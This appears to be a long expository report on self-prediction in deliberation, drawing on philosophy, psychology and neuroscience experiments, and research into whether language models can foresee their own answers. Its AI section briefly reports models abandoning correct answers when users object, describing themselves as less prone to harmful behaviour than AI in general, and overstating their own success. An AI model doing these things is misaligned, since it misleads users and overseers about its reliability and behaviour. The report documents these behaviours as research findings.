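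In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that Joyce's dispute with Levi is mostly about words. Joyce thinks an intention includes a belief about what you will do, so as you make up your mind you become more confident that you will choose one option. Levi doesn't count this growing intention as a prediction. But both agree that people who are deciding can set aside the evidence about what they are likely to do, and that this evidence shouldn't affect how good an option looks. Joyce thinks it is always a mistake to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". He accepts that an action has a probability, but avoids the mistake by leaving that probability out when he calculates the action's value.

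### When the evidence predicts failure

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek misses the real problem by concentrating on easy choices, such as ordering wine. In an example she takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, someone who has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions is considering whether to train for a marathon. They would go against the evidence if they believed they would succeed, but if they believe they will probably fail, it is hard to see how they can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova thinks women considering a career in philosophy face the same problem, because they are more likely than men to leave the field.

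Vavova compares this runner with one who is sure to train properly but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But keeping up the training is up to the first runner, unlike the result of the lottery. She argues that the first runner would be wrong to treat their 30% as though it came from a lottery, and that doing so may make them fail. She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without eliminating it. The statistics can still help, for example by showing a smoker that quitting without support is likely to fail.

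Vavova is right that the two runners should respond differently, but this doesn't require different forecasts. The first runner's record of broken resolutions is evidence about how they tend to use their control, so they can believe the forecast without denying that they have control. They can also make failure less likely, such as by finding a training partner, and then revise the forecast, while the second runner can only wait for the draw. Vavova suggests that the first runner's credence in failure might reasonably be lower than the statistics indicate because the outcome is up to them. That seems too generous, since the outcome was also up to them each time they gave up.

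### Certain, but not out of your hands

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft from April 2026, Hieronymi (2026) gives a clearer account of what it means for something to be up to you. She considers "happy cases", in which people are certain that they will do what they also think they should do, such as marrying their partner. If knowing what you will decide made it unreasonable to decide, these people would have nothing left to decide. She thinks that this confuses being certain of an outcome with believing that it doesn't depend on your decision:

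| | Your decision affects it | Your decision doesn't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **You are certain** | You will marry your partner | You will die someday |
| **You are uncertain** | Which of two good jobs you will take | Whether a genetic condition with a 30% risk of becoming fatal will do so |

Deciding makes sense in both cases on the left but is pointless in both on the right, even though you don't know how the genetic condition will develop. You are certain of the marriage partly because you are certain that you will decide on it, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that you needn't decide.

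Hieronymi also explains why a prediction can't take the place of a decision. You might expect to lose a tennis match because your opponent is better, or decide to lose because you want to save your strength. You answer the question of whether you *will* lose with evidence, and the question of whether *to* lose with reasons for losing. In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your belief doesn't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, they also have to make you decide to walk.

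An opponent could say that someone who is certain of marrying their partner is certain because they have already decided. Hieronymi admits that this may happen if you predict your choice by going through the reasons for it, because you may decide along the way. She therefore considers predictions that come from another source. Suppose a close friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment of you. You now believe that you will adopt, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. Over the next weeks you come to see them that way. Hieronymi thinks that you can keep your belief throughout, and that you will only become more convinced that your friend knows you well.

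In another example, you pay the neuroscientists to make sure you decide to take a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, before the chip has acted, you decide to stay on the couch. You are still sure the scientists will change your mind, and at 7:30 you think you might as well go. The opponent could say that you decided to walk when you hired the scientists, but you have since decided against it without changing your forecast. The opponent could also say that you must lose confidence in the scientists just before 7:30, but the story gives you no reason to doubt them.

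The adoption is better evidence than the walk that a person can be certain of a choice and still have a reason to deliberate. If the chip will make you decide to walk whatever you think of the weather, your walk depends on your decision, but your decision doesn't depend on how you weigh the reasons. You could reasonably ask why you should think about the weather at all. In the adoption case, your friend's prediction is accurate because she knows how you will weigh the reasons, so the weighing still matters. If you heard her prediction and stopped thinking about the adoption, the prediction might even turn out to be false.

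Levi could reply that once you fully believe you will adopt, refusing is no longer a serious possibility, so you have no choice to make. Hieronymi agrees that deciding whether to do something means settling a question with two possible answers, but she denies that you must seriously imagine a future with the other answer. When you work out whether twice two is four, you rule out "no" without imagining a world in which it is true. The comparison is imperfect because refusing to adopt is easy to imagine and may deserve careful thought. But you can think carefully about refusing while believing you won't, just as you can work out what would happen if you ordered the white.

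A prediction about your own decision causes trouble when it conflicts with what you think you should do. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White, who has learned a friend's secret and expects to give it away sooner or later. In one version, Pierre reveals it now to impress a popular crowd, reasoning that he will betray his friend anyway. In another, he reveals it now because he expects he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do much more harm. He makes the same prediction in both versions but seems to use it as an excuse only in the first, so the fault lies in how he uses the prediction.

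### Whether certainty removes the feeling of freedom

Hieronymi's cases show how someone can decide without being ignorant of their choice, but they don't explain why the options would feel open. The philosopher David Velleman offers an explanation that doesn't depend on ignorance. According to Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks an intention is a self-fulfilling belief, the belief that you will do something because you have that very belief. If you come to believe in this way that you will go to a party, you will go, and the same is true of staying at home. Either belief would be correct if you adopted it, even though the two contradict each other. Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom", because the evidence doesn't force you to adopt one belief instead of the other.

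Each of these beliefs is a fixed point, in this report's terms. The Nora who follows any forecast is in the same position, except that she gets her forecast from someone else. Velleman's account also explains why people feel that they settle what will happen. I can't make a coin land heads by believing that it will, but in his view I can make myself go to the party by forming the intention to go.

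You can still know in advance which belief you will adopt. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever side lands face up will be correct, but if the coin is biased, you can predict which side that will be. Similarly, someone who knows you well could predict which intention you will form and tell you.

*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts like Velleman's face significant problems and that accounts based on ignorance, such as Levi's, are more promising. On these accounts, people who are deliberating feel free partly because their evidence leaves open how they will decide. If the feeling comes from ignorance, someone who fully trusts the friend's prediction of the adoption should feel less free than before. If Velleman is right, that person could feel just as free, because the intention to refuse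 would also make itself true.

Self-prediction causes more trouble for someone who dislikes being predictable. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a rebel called Bob, who defies predictions like the red and green box. In one version Bob also predicts his own actions, so he can't both always predict correctly and always rebel.

Askell thinks Bob might have to give up the rebellion. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between making up his mind and acting, he will never succeed in defying himself. She also uses Bob to question Joyce's claim that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a mistake. If Bob enjoys surprising himself, he can reasonably take his own forecast into account. Suppose he likes toast and porridge equally but is 90% sure he will have toast. Porridge would be more of a surprise, so he has a reason to choose it. His forecast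 now affects what his options are worth, and the forecast may never settle. The people in Hieronymi's happy cases don't have this problem, because they want what they expect to choose.

### An ignorance that comes with the role

If Levi's thesis is right, an agent's ignorance of its choice follows from its role as the chooser, so a faster processor wouldn't remove it. The agent could forecast its rival's next move, or its own move tomorrow, but while choosing today's move it would have no forecast of that move to use. A designer could arrange this by dividing the agent in two, as in one of Rabinowicz's interpretations of the thesis. One part would forecast the agent's behavior, and the other would choose without access to that forecast.

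Liu and Price describe two imaginary machines that decide whether to go left or right. One tosses a coin inside itself and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that. It can't predict anything during the toss because its processor is offline. An agent like the second machine would be ignorant of its choice only because of how it was built.

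If Hájek and Hieronymi are right, a designer doesn't need to prevent an agent from predicting its own decisions. The agent can know, or be nearly sure, what it will choose, as long as it still compares its options and acts on the comparison. Levi's 2007 position is closer to this than his slogan suggests, because he lets the agent have the prediction and objects only to its using the prediction to value its options. Self-AIXI meets Levi's condition, since it predicts its next action but ignores that prediction when it scores the alternatives.

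The remaining disagreement is about what the agent should do when it becomes certain. Suppose your friend mistakenly tells you that you will refuse to adopt, though you would choose to adopt if you thought it through. If you believed her and stopped treating adoption as an option, you would refuse and never discover her mistake. Levi would have you set the belief aside before you deliberate, while Hieronymi would let you keep it as you weigh the reasons and give it up if the reasons lead you to adopt. A designer could build either procedure, but Hieronymi's has the advantage of letting the agent use the forecast while it is still choosing, for example to book a taxi for a party it expects to attend.

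## Experiments on prediction and the feeling of freedom in people

Hieronymi's examples of people who are certain what they will choose are imaginary, so they don't show how often real people foresee their choices or how free they feel when they do. Lloyd thinks we have the impression of free will because we don't know our choices in advance, and Yudkowsky's account also relies partly on this ignorance. If Lloyd and Yudkowsky are right, people should often fail to foresee their choices and should feel freer when a choice is harder to foresee. Psychologists have collected evidence on both points, though usually while studying something else.

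### How well people predict their own behavior

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked people to predict whether they and their peers would act generously, and compared the predictions with what people did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for American students in three situations:

| Action | Students who said they would do it | Students' prediction for their peers | Students who did it |
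|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students predicted their peers fairly well but greatly overestimated themselves. They might still have known more about themselves than anyone else did, because even if everyone exaggerates their chance of voting, those who say they will vote may still be much more likely to vote than those who say they won't. To check this, Dunning's team calculated the correlation between predictions and behavior, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. It was 0.51 for people predicting their own vote and 0.48 for peers who knew only five facts about the person's view of the election.

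Voting records show the same weakness in much larger samples. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote*, checked 29,403 survey interviews against public records and found that people's past voting was a better predictor of whether they would vote than their own forecasts. In *What Does "Intending to Vote" Mean?* (2012), the same researchers compared two elections. Of the people who said they would vote, 13% in one election and 54% in the other didn't. Of those who said they wouldn't, 56% and 39% voted. A wish to look like a good citizen might explain why some people wrongly said they would vote, but it can't easily explain why others wrongly said they wouldn't.

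Some people may have had doubts that they didn't admit. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers studied 4,463 people whom campaign workers had telephoned. Among those who said they would vote, people whom callers rated certain to vote were twice as likely to do so as people rated unlikely to. In a second study, of 3,064 people, the callers' accuracy came from nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. A person's stated forecast may therefore be less accurate than their private one.

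People also seem to ignore evidence they already have. Buehler et al. (1994) found that people underestimated how long they would take to finish their own tasks, but not how long other people would take. When the researchers asked participants to think aloud, they mostly described plans for finishing the task and seldom mentioned how long similar tasks had taken them before. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their predictions with relevant past experiences.

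Lloyd's theorem doesn't describe this kind of ignorance, because these people could have improved their forecasts just by remembering what had happened last time, without simulating their own brains. Self-prediction isn't always poor. In a study Dunning describes, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children, and a week later they had the chance to donate. Spanish children gave on average as many as they had predicted, while British children gave many fewer.

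In some of these studies, people may not have been predicting at all. Moran's idea of transparency implies that someone asked "Will you vote?" may answer by considering whether voting is worthwhile. They are then stating an intention, which they may later fail to carry out. This would explain why people, when asked about themselves, ignore circumstances that they know affect others. In another of Dunning's studies, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%.

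These results show that people often don't know what they will do, but not that they feel unsure. A student who confidently says she will vote and then stays at home felt no uncertainty about her choice when she made the prediction, so her ignorance can't have made her options seem open in the way Yudkowsky describes. A theory that explains the feeling of freedom by ignorance therefore needs evidence about how predictable people *think* they are.

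### Whether unpredictable choices feel freer

*People believe they have more free will than others* (Pronin and Kugler, 2010) provides some of that evidence. In the first experiment, American students rated events in their own lives as less predictable than those in their peers' lives. In two others, people thought they had more possible futures, both good and bad, than their peers. In a fourth, people thought desires and intentions guided their own behavior more than other people's.

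The first result was replicated, but with a smaller effect. In *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 47 students in Hong Kong and two online samples of 126 and 858 American students. Participants rated how predictable three past events, such as which university they chose, and three future ones, such as whom they would marry, were for themselves and for others. The gap between the two sets of ratings was measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary between people. It was 1.08 standard deviations in the original experiment and averaged 0.36 in the new studies.

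In those comparisons, each participant rated either themselves or someone else. In the largest study, the researchers also had 434 participants rate both, and the gap disappeared, with both ratings averaging 3.44 out of 7. The researchers say the reason is unclear, but people may have noticed the inconsistency and corrected it. If so, few people believe on reflection that they are harder to predict than others. They tend to think of their own future as more open when they aren't comparing it with anyone else's.

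It is also unclear how the ratings relate to freedom. Pronin and Kugler treated unpredictability as part of free will, but Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that the usual questionnaires about free will don't directly mention it. One of the six events was failure in dating, which may be hard to predict without being anyone's decision. None of the ratings measured how free people felt while choosing.

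*The experience of freedom in decisions* (Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister, 2015) reports six experiments on whether people's feeling of freedom depends on how they choose or on what they expect to get. People said they felt freer when they expected or received a good outcome and when the decision was easy. Uncertainty, effort and conflict between reasons generally had no effect or made people feel less free.

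People felt freer when choosing between two equally good options than between two equally bad ones. This is especially hard to reconcile with the view that people feel free because they can't foresee what they will choose, since both choices should be about equally hard to foresee.

The researchers don't conclude that easy choices really are freer. In *Functional Freedom* (2017), Lau and Hiemisch compare choosing between a tasty apple and a rotten one with choosing between giving a conference speech and going sailing with a friend who is free only that weekend. Almost everyone will take the tasty apple. The choice about the weekend is much harder to predict, and they count it as freer because the person has to settle it by deciding what matters more to them, although it may not feel freer.

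In a later study, Lau's team asked participants to choose which of three children's homes should receive a donation. *Do we feel free when we make hard decisions?* (Research Outreach, 2021), a feature the team approved, reports that participants felt freest when the information about the homes didn't conflict, but judged high-conflict decisions to be less predetermined and more self-determined. When the team repeated the research with people from the United States and Germany, participants also associated high-conflict decisions with more openness and less predictability.

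This separates two things people might mean by feeling free. One is a pleasant sense that nothing stands in the way of getting what you want, which is strongest when the choice is easy. The other is closer to apparent free will, and is stronger when the choice is hard. The evidence therefore fits Lloyd's explanation better if he means that ignorance makes a choice look open than if he means that it makes people feel free. Even then, the evidence is indirect, because conflicting reasons make a choice harder to foresee but also give the chooser more to decide.

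People can also feel free while someone else steers their choice. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* describes an experiment with forcing, a technique magicians use to make people likely to choose a particular item. Participants rated how free from restrictions they felt. The way the experimenters presented the choice affected these ratings, which averaged about 80 when the choice was explicit and 67 when it was implicit.

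### What people think about perfect predictions

If people feel free because they believe nobody can predict them, learning that scientists could do so should weaken their belief in free will. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested this by describing future brain scanners that predict every decision perfectly. Most participants still thought people in this situation had free will and were responsible for what they did. They changed their minds only if the scientists could also manipulate the decisions. The results were similar when mindreaders made the predictions.

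*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, describes a scenario in which a woman named Jill wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions, including how she will vote, before she is aware of making them. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. Of the 122 students whose answers the researchers analyzed, 88.5% agreed that Jill had free will when the scientists predicted what she did, and 87.7% agreed that she made choices. Only 12.3% agreed that people wouldn't have free will if this technology existed.

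Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubt that participants accepted the story. They gave 102 people the original wording with additional questions. Of those who read that scientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94% said she made her choice freely, while everyone who read that scientists manipulated it said she did not. But among those who called the predicted vote free, 69% said Jill could still have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. Rose and colleagues think these people assumed that Jill's decision wasn't determined, even though the story implied that it was.

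This criticism depends on what participants meant by "could". McCarthy's "I can, but I won't" applies to Jill too. Someone might accept that the scanner was certain to be right and still say she could have voted differently, meaning she would have done so if she had chosen to. Participants may have said this less often about the manipulated Jill because the scientists, not her own reasons, controlled her choice. But Rose and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people imagined rolling time back and letting events unfold again. Their answers suggested that they added an undetermined choice to the story. This result is harder to explain by a different meaning of "could", so it supports the criticism better.

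Neither group of researchers tested what would happen if Jill knew the predictions. The scientists keep their forecast sealed, so she can't deliberately do the opposite. Because Jill doesn't know her choices in advance, all of Nahmias's results are compatible with the view that freedom feels real because we don't know our own choices in advance. But the results do count against the idea that people believe in free will only because they think nobody could know their choices.

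### Brain activity before a conscious choice

Real experiments on brain activity are much less impressive than Jill's scanner. The physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the most famous one in 1983. They asked a few volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move around a clock face. After each movement, the volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement.

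On average, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the volunteers reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet's team concluded that the brain starts to prepare a movement roughly a third of a second before the person is aware of deciding to make it.

Many writers take Libet's experiment to show that free will is an illusion. According to the philosopher Fischborn, their argument assumes that people ordinarily think a free decision can't be determined by earlier brain activity. The dispute about Jill is partly about that assumption. Separately, the experiment also seems to show that an observer can know about a choice before the chooser does.

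The readiness potential is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so Libet's team averaged about 40 movements at a time. They lined up the recordings at the moment of movement and looked at the activity before it. This shows what usually comes before a movement, but not how often the same activity occurs without one. Without knowing that, we can't tell how well the readiness potential predicts a movement.

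In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues had fourteen people lie in a brain scanner and press a left or right button whenever they liked. A computer program learned to predict which button they would press from patterns of brain activity recorded up to about seven seconds before they were aware of deciding. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A forecast this accurate removes only about 3% of the uncertainty, measured in bits, about a choice between two equally likely options.

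In a 2013 follow-up by Soon's team, people chose whether to add or subtract numbers. Why Evolution Is True's *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013) reports that a program predicted their choices four seconds before the conscious decision and was right about 60% of the time. These predictions were no more accurate than those in 2008 and came closer to the decision, although the article presents them as part of a trend towards more accurate and earlier predictions.

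An observer may not need a scanner to make these predictions. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could predict such choices about as accurately from a person's previous button presses, because people are bad at choosing randomly. The person also remembers at least some of those presses and could use them to make the same forecast.

Electrodes inside the brain allow more accurate predictions over shorter periods. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported recordings from patients with electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. Using the activity of 256 neurons, they could predict a decision to move with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported being aware of it.

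### A different explanation of the readiness potential

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 2012 that most of the readiness potential isn't a sign of a decision. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, with a weak push towards movement because the experimenter has asked the person to move at some point. The person moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold.

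Suppose a man wanders back and forth along a path and rings a bell whenever he reaches the gate at the end. If we film only the last minute before each ring and average the films, he will seem to walk steadily towards the gate. But he may not have planned to ring the bell until he got there, and he often came just as close and turned back. In the same way, averaging the brain activity before each movement produces a smooth build-up even if each decision comes only at the end.

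The team tested the model by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to move as quickly as possible when they heard one. The volunteers couldn't have been preparing for the clicks, yet their fastest responses followed a build-up similar to the readiness potential. The model predicts this because people should respond fastest when activity is already close to the threshold by chance. On this explanation, an observer can't see the decision half a second early because it hasn't been made yet.

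We may also learn little from the readiness potential about choices that people care about. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity might receive $1,000, and in others both charities would receive the same amount regardless. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered.

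Libet's basic result rests on few studies. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined the results of similar experiments and found timing largely consistent with Libet's. But only six studies had measured the gap between the start of the brain activity and the awareness of wanting to move, and the estimate of that gap was very uncertain.

### An observer's forecast and the chooser's own

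None of these experiments tested how well people could predict their own choices. Libet asked his volunteers when they became aware of wanting to move, not whether they had expected to. He also told them to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move, which discouraged them from foreseeing it. Volunteers sometimes said that they had planned a movement anyway, and so knew they were about to move. Libet treated those trials separately, and in them the readiness potential began about a second before the movement.

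The experiments suggest that, at least shortly before a choice, an observer can have information about it that the chooser lacks. But you can forecast many of your choices from habit without knowing the state of your neurons.

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues let people react to a forecast of their own movements. Volunteers pressed a button on the floor with a foot whenever they chose, and scored a point if a light was green when they pressed it. A computer monitored their readiness potential and turned the light red as a signal to stop when it predicted a movement. They could cancel the movement only if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began.

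The red light showed people a prediction that they were about to move. Like the contrary box, they could make the prediction false, unless the light came on in the last fifth of a second before the movement, when it was too late to stop. This supports Ismael's view that people can defy predictions they learn about, although only if they learn about them early enough. But the volunteers stopped because the rules required it, and the experiment didn't measure whether seeing the prediction made them feel less free.

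Together, the studies of people qualify Lloyd's claim. People often fail to foresee what they will do, but many feel no uncertainty because they confidently expect to do something else. Hard choices do seem more open and less predictable to them, as Lloyd would expect. But they feel freest when a choice is easy and the outcome is good, which is when their choices should be easiest for them to foresee. To find out whether ignorance itself makes options seem open, researchers would need to change what people know about their own choices and nothing else. For example, they could show only half of the participants an accurate forecast of their choice before they make it, then ask everyone whether they could have chosen differently.

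## Language models asked to predict their own answers

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times without its remembering the earlier answers, record all its internal activity, and change part of that activity to see how the answer changes. They couldn't run these experiments on a person. Language models are also a good test of whether ignorance of one's own choices arises without being designed in, because nobody gave them anything like the chicken rule.

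### How a model arrives at an answer

Given the text so far, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a separate step picks one. The program adds this token to the text and repeats both steps on the longer text until the answer is complete. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, therefore treat a model as a policy whose actions are next words.

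How much chance enters the answer depends on a setting called the temperature. Suppose someone asks a model to name an animal, and it gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The picking step raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Temperature | Cat | Bear | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
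| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature. At temperature 1, even a perfect self-prediction could only give "cat" a 60% chance, because the answer is drawn at random. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so if the model still can't predict its answer, it must lack access to what its own calculation will produce.

A language model can mispredict its own answer because "Name an animal" and "Which animal would you name?" are different texts, and the model runs a separate calculation for each. Its design doesn't guarantee that both calculations will produce the same animal.

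Models can't reliably tell how random their own answers are either. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*) asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Each model judged its own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance. But temperature acts only after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model could learn about it only from the tokens already picked. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can foresee its choices.

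### Training a model to foresee its answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether training could give models this access. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". They asked for a property of the answer because the model could produce the answer itself by simply continuing the text. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers recorded its actual continuation in a separate session at temperature 0.

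Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of text it hadn't seen in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model might learn this from the examples alone, as an outsider could. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior:

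| Model whose answers they tested | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy when the other model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Although GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, it predicted Llama's behavior much less accurately than Llama did, and it stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

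The trained models could also estimate the odds of answers they gave only sometimes. On one task, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted probabilities and its actual ones at temperature 1 from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Its training examples contained only its most likely answers, so it couldn't have learned the odds directly from them.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. When asked about the mountain, the model may first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", and then pick out the second character, "u". A model that does this has made its choice early instead of predicting it, as Lloyd would expect.

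Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't beat the simple guess when asked to name the main character of a story they would write, or to say how long an answer would be. A story takes hundreds of calculations, each depending on the token picked before it, and the model had to predict the result without writing the story out. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

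### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model may predict its own answers better than another model can simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by including nearly identical models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. They tested 21 models, none of which had been trained to predict its own answers.

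In one experiment, researchers used pairs of sentences that differed in a single feature, which made one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce, then asked it which was better English. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than its near twin's. They didn't, and an experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result. A model might reasonably prefer a sentence it is less likely to produce, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove a lack of self-knowledge. But this can't explain why the model had no advantage over its twin.

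Naphade and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage in more recent models, also without special training. In one of four tasks, a model had to predict a given word among the first ten of an answer it hadn't written yet. The best model got about 60% right. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). The researchers didn't test how well nearly identical models predict each other, however, so similarity between the predicting model and the predicted one could explain some of the difference.

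Another of their tasks comes closer to a real decision. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded how often each model chose each option after writing out its reasoning. They then asked each model to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Separately, they asked it to choose immediately. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate choices were.

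The model may have appeared to show foresight just because the request for a forecast made it consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found that, in a smaller model, this request spread attention more evenly over the text. They suggest that this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma, like the one the model would give if it wrote out its reasoning. If so, the forecast was a better quick decision rather than a prediction.

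### What models say they would do

People usually forecast their behavior in kinds of situations, such as whether they would stop to help a stranger. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models for forecasts of this sort. They used nine tests and twelve model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, for each of many exam subjects. The researchers then checked how well various forecasts matched these rates:

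| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behavior of other models, with no forecast at all | 0.53 |

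Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI in general, and worse than looking at what other models did. Giving a model its own past results raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same results reached 0.28. The three leading models didn't describe themselves detectably more accurately than smaller models did, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

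On some tests, nearly all models did poorly on the same subjects, so a model had few distinctive traits to predict. But models differed widely on a test of demographic bias, and there too, asking a model about itself worked only as well as asking it about AI in general, with both scoring 0.26.

On tests of harmful behavior, models given only a description of the situation also forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Dunning's students made a similar mistake when they overestimated how often they would act well. But the students' forecasts of their own votes were at least as informative as their peers' forecasts, which wasn't true of the models.

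Training helped models forecast the behavior it covered, but it also changed that behavior. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections. If learning to report this figure makes it give in to only 20%, its forecast is already wrong. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. It resembles the pollster's problem, except that here teaching the model the forecast changes the result. The training also did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behavior.

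Binder and colleagues had more success, perhaps because a model can represent its next answer in the calculation that produces it, so training can teach the model to report a feature of that answer. But no single calculation represents how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. To know that, the model needs a record of what it has done, and an outsider can read the same record.

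Other comparisons between what models say and do give mixed results. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 25 models' descriptions of their dispositions poorly predicted how they acted in matching situations. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation to do various tasks and, in separate sessions, tended to pick the tasks they had rated higher. This shows some consistency, but if most models favor the same tasks, an outsider could have made the same predictions.

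A model's statements about what it will do predict its behavior better when they are still in its context. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that stated intentions substantially predicted behavior within the same session. Within a session, the model calculates its next words from text that includes its earlier statement, so the statement may help make itself true, as a forecast does for the Nora who follows forecasts.

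### Forecasts of success

A model can also predict whether it will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success, although most could predict to some extent which tasks they were more likely to solve.

The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned from their failures, turned down more contracts, and made more money. All the models chose fairly rationally given their own forecasts, so they lost money mainly because the forecasts were too high. In longer programming tasks, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as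 they worked.

Newer models are still overconfident. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate on a set of command-line tasks by 13 percentage points, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, they overestimated it by 15 and 41 points.

These forecasts require more than knowing one's own choice. A model could foresee every line of the program it would write and still not know whether the program would work. An outsider may forecast just as accurately, because a hard question is usually hard for everyone.

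Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this using activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. They trained probes, simple programs that look for patterns in these numbers, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes usually did as well with another model's activations as with the model's own. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about three-quarters or more of the questions, which could hide any special knowledge a model has about its own answers.

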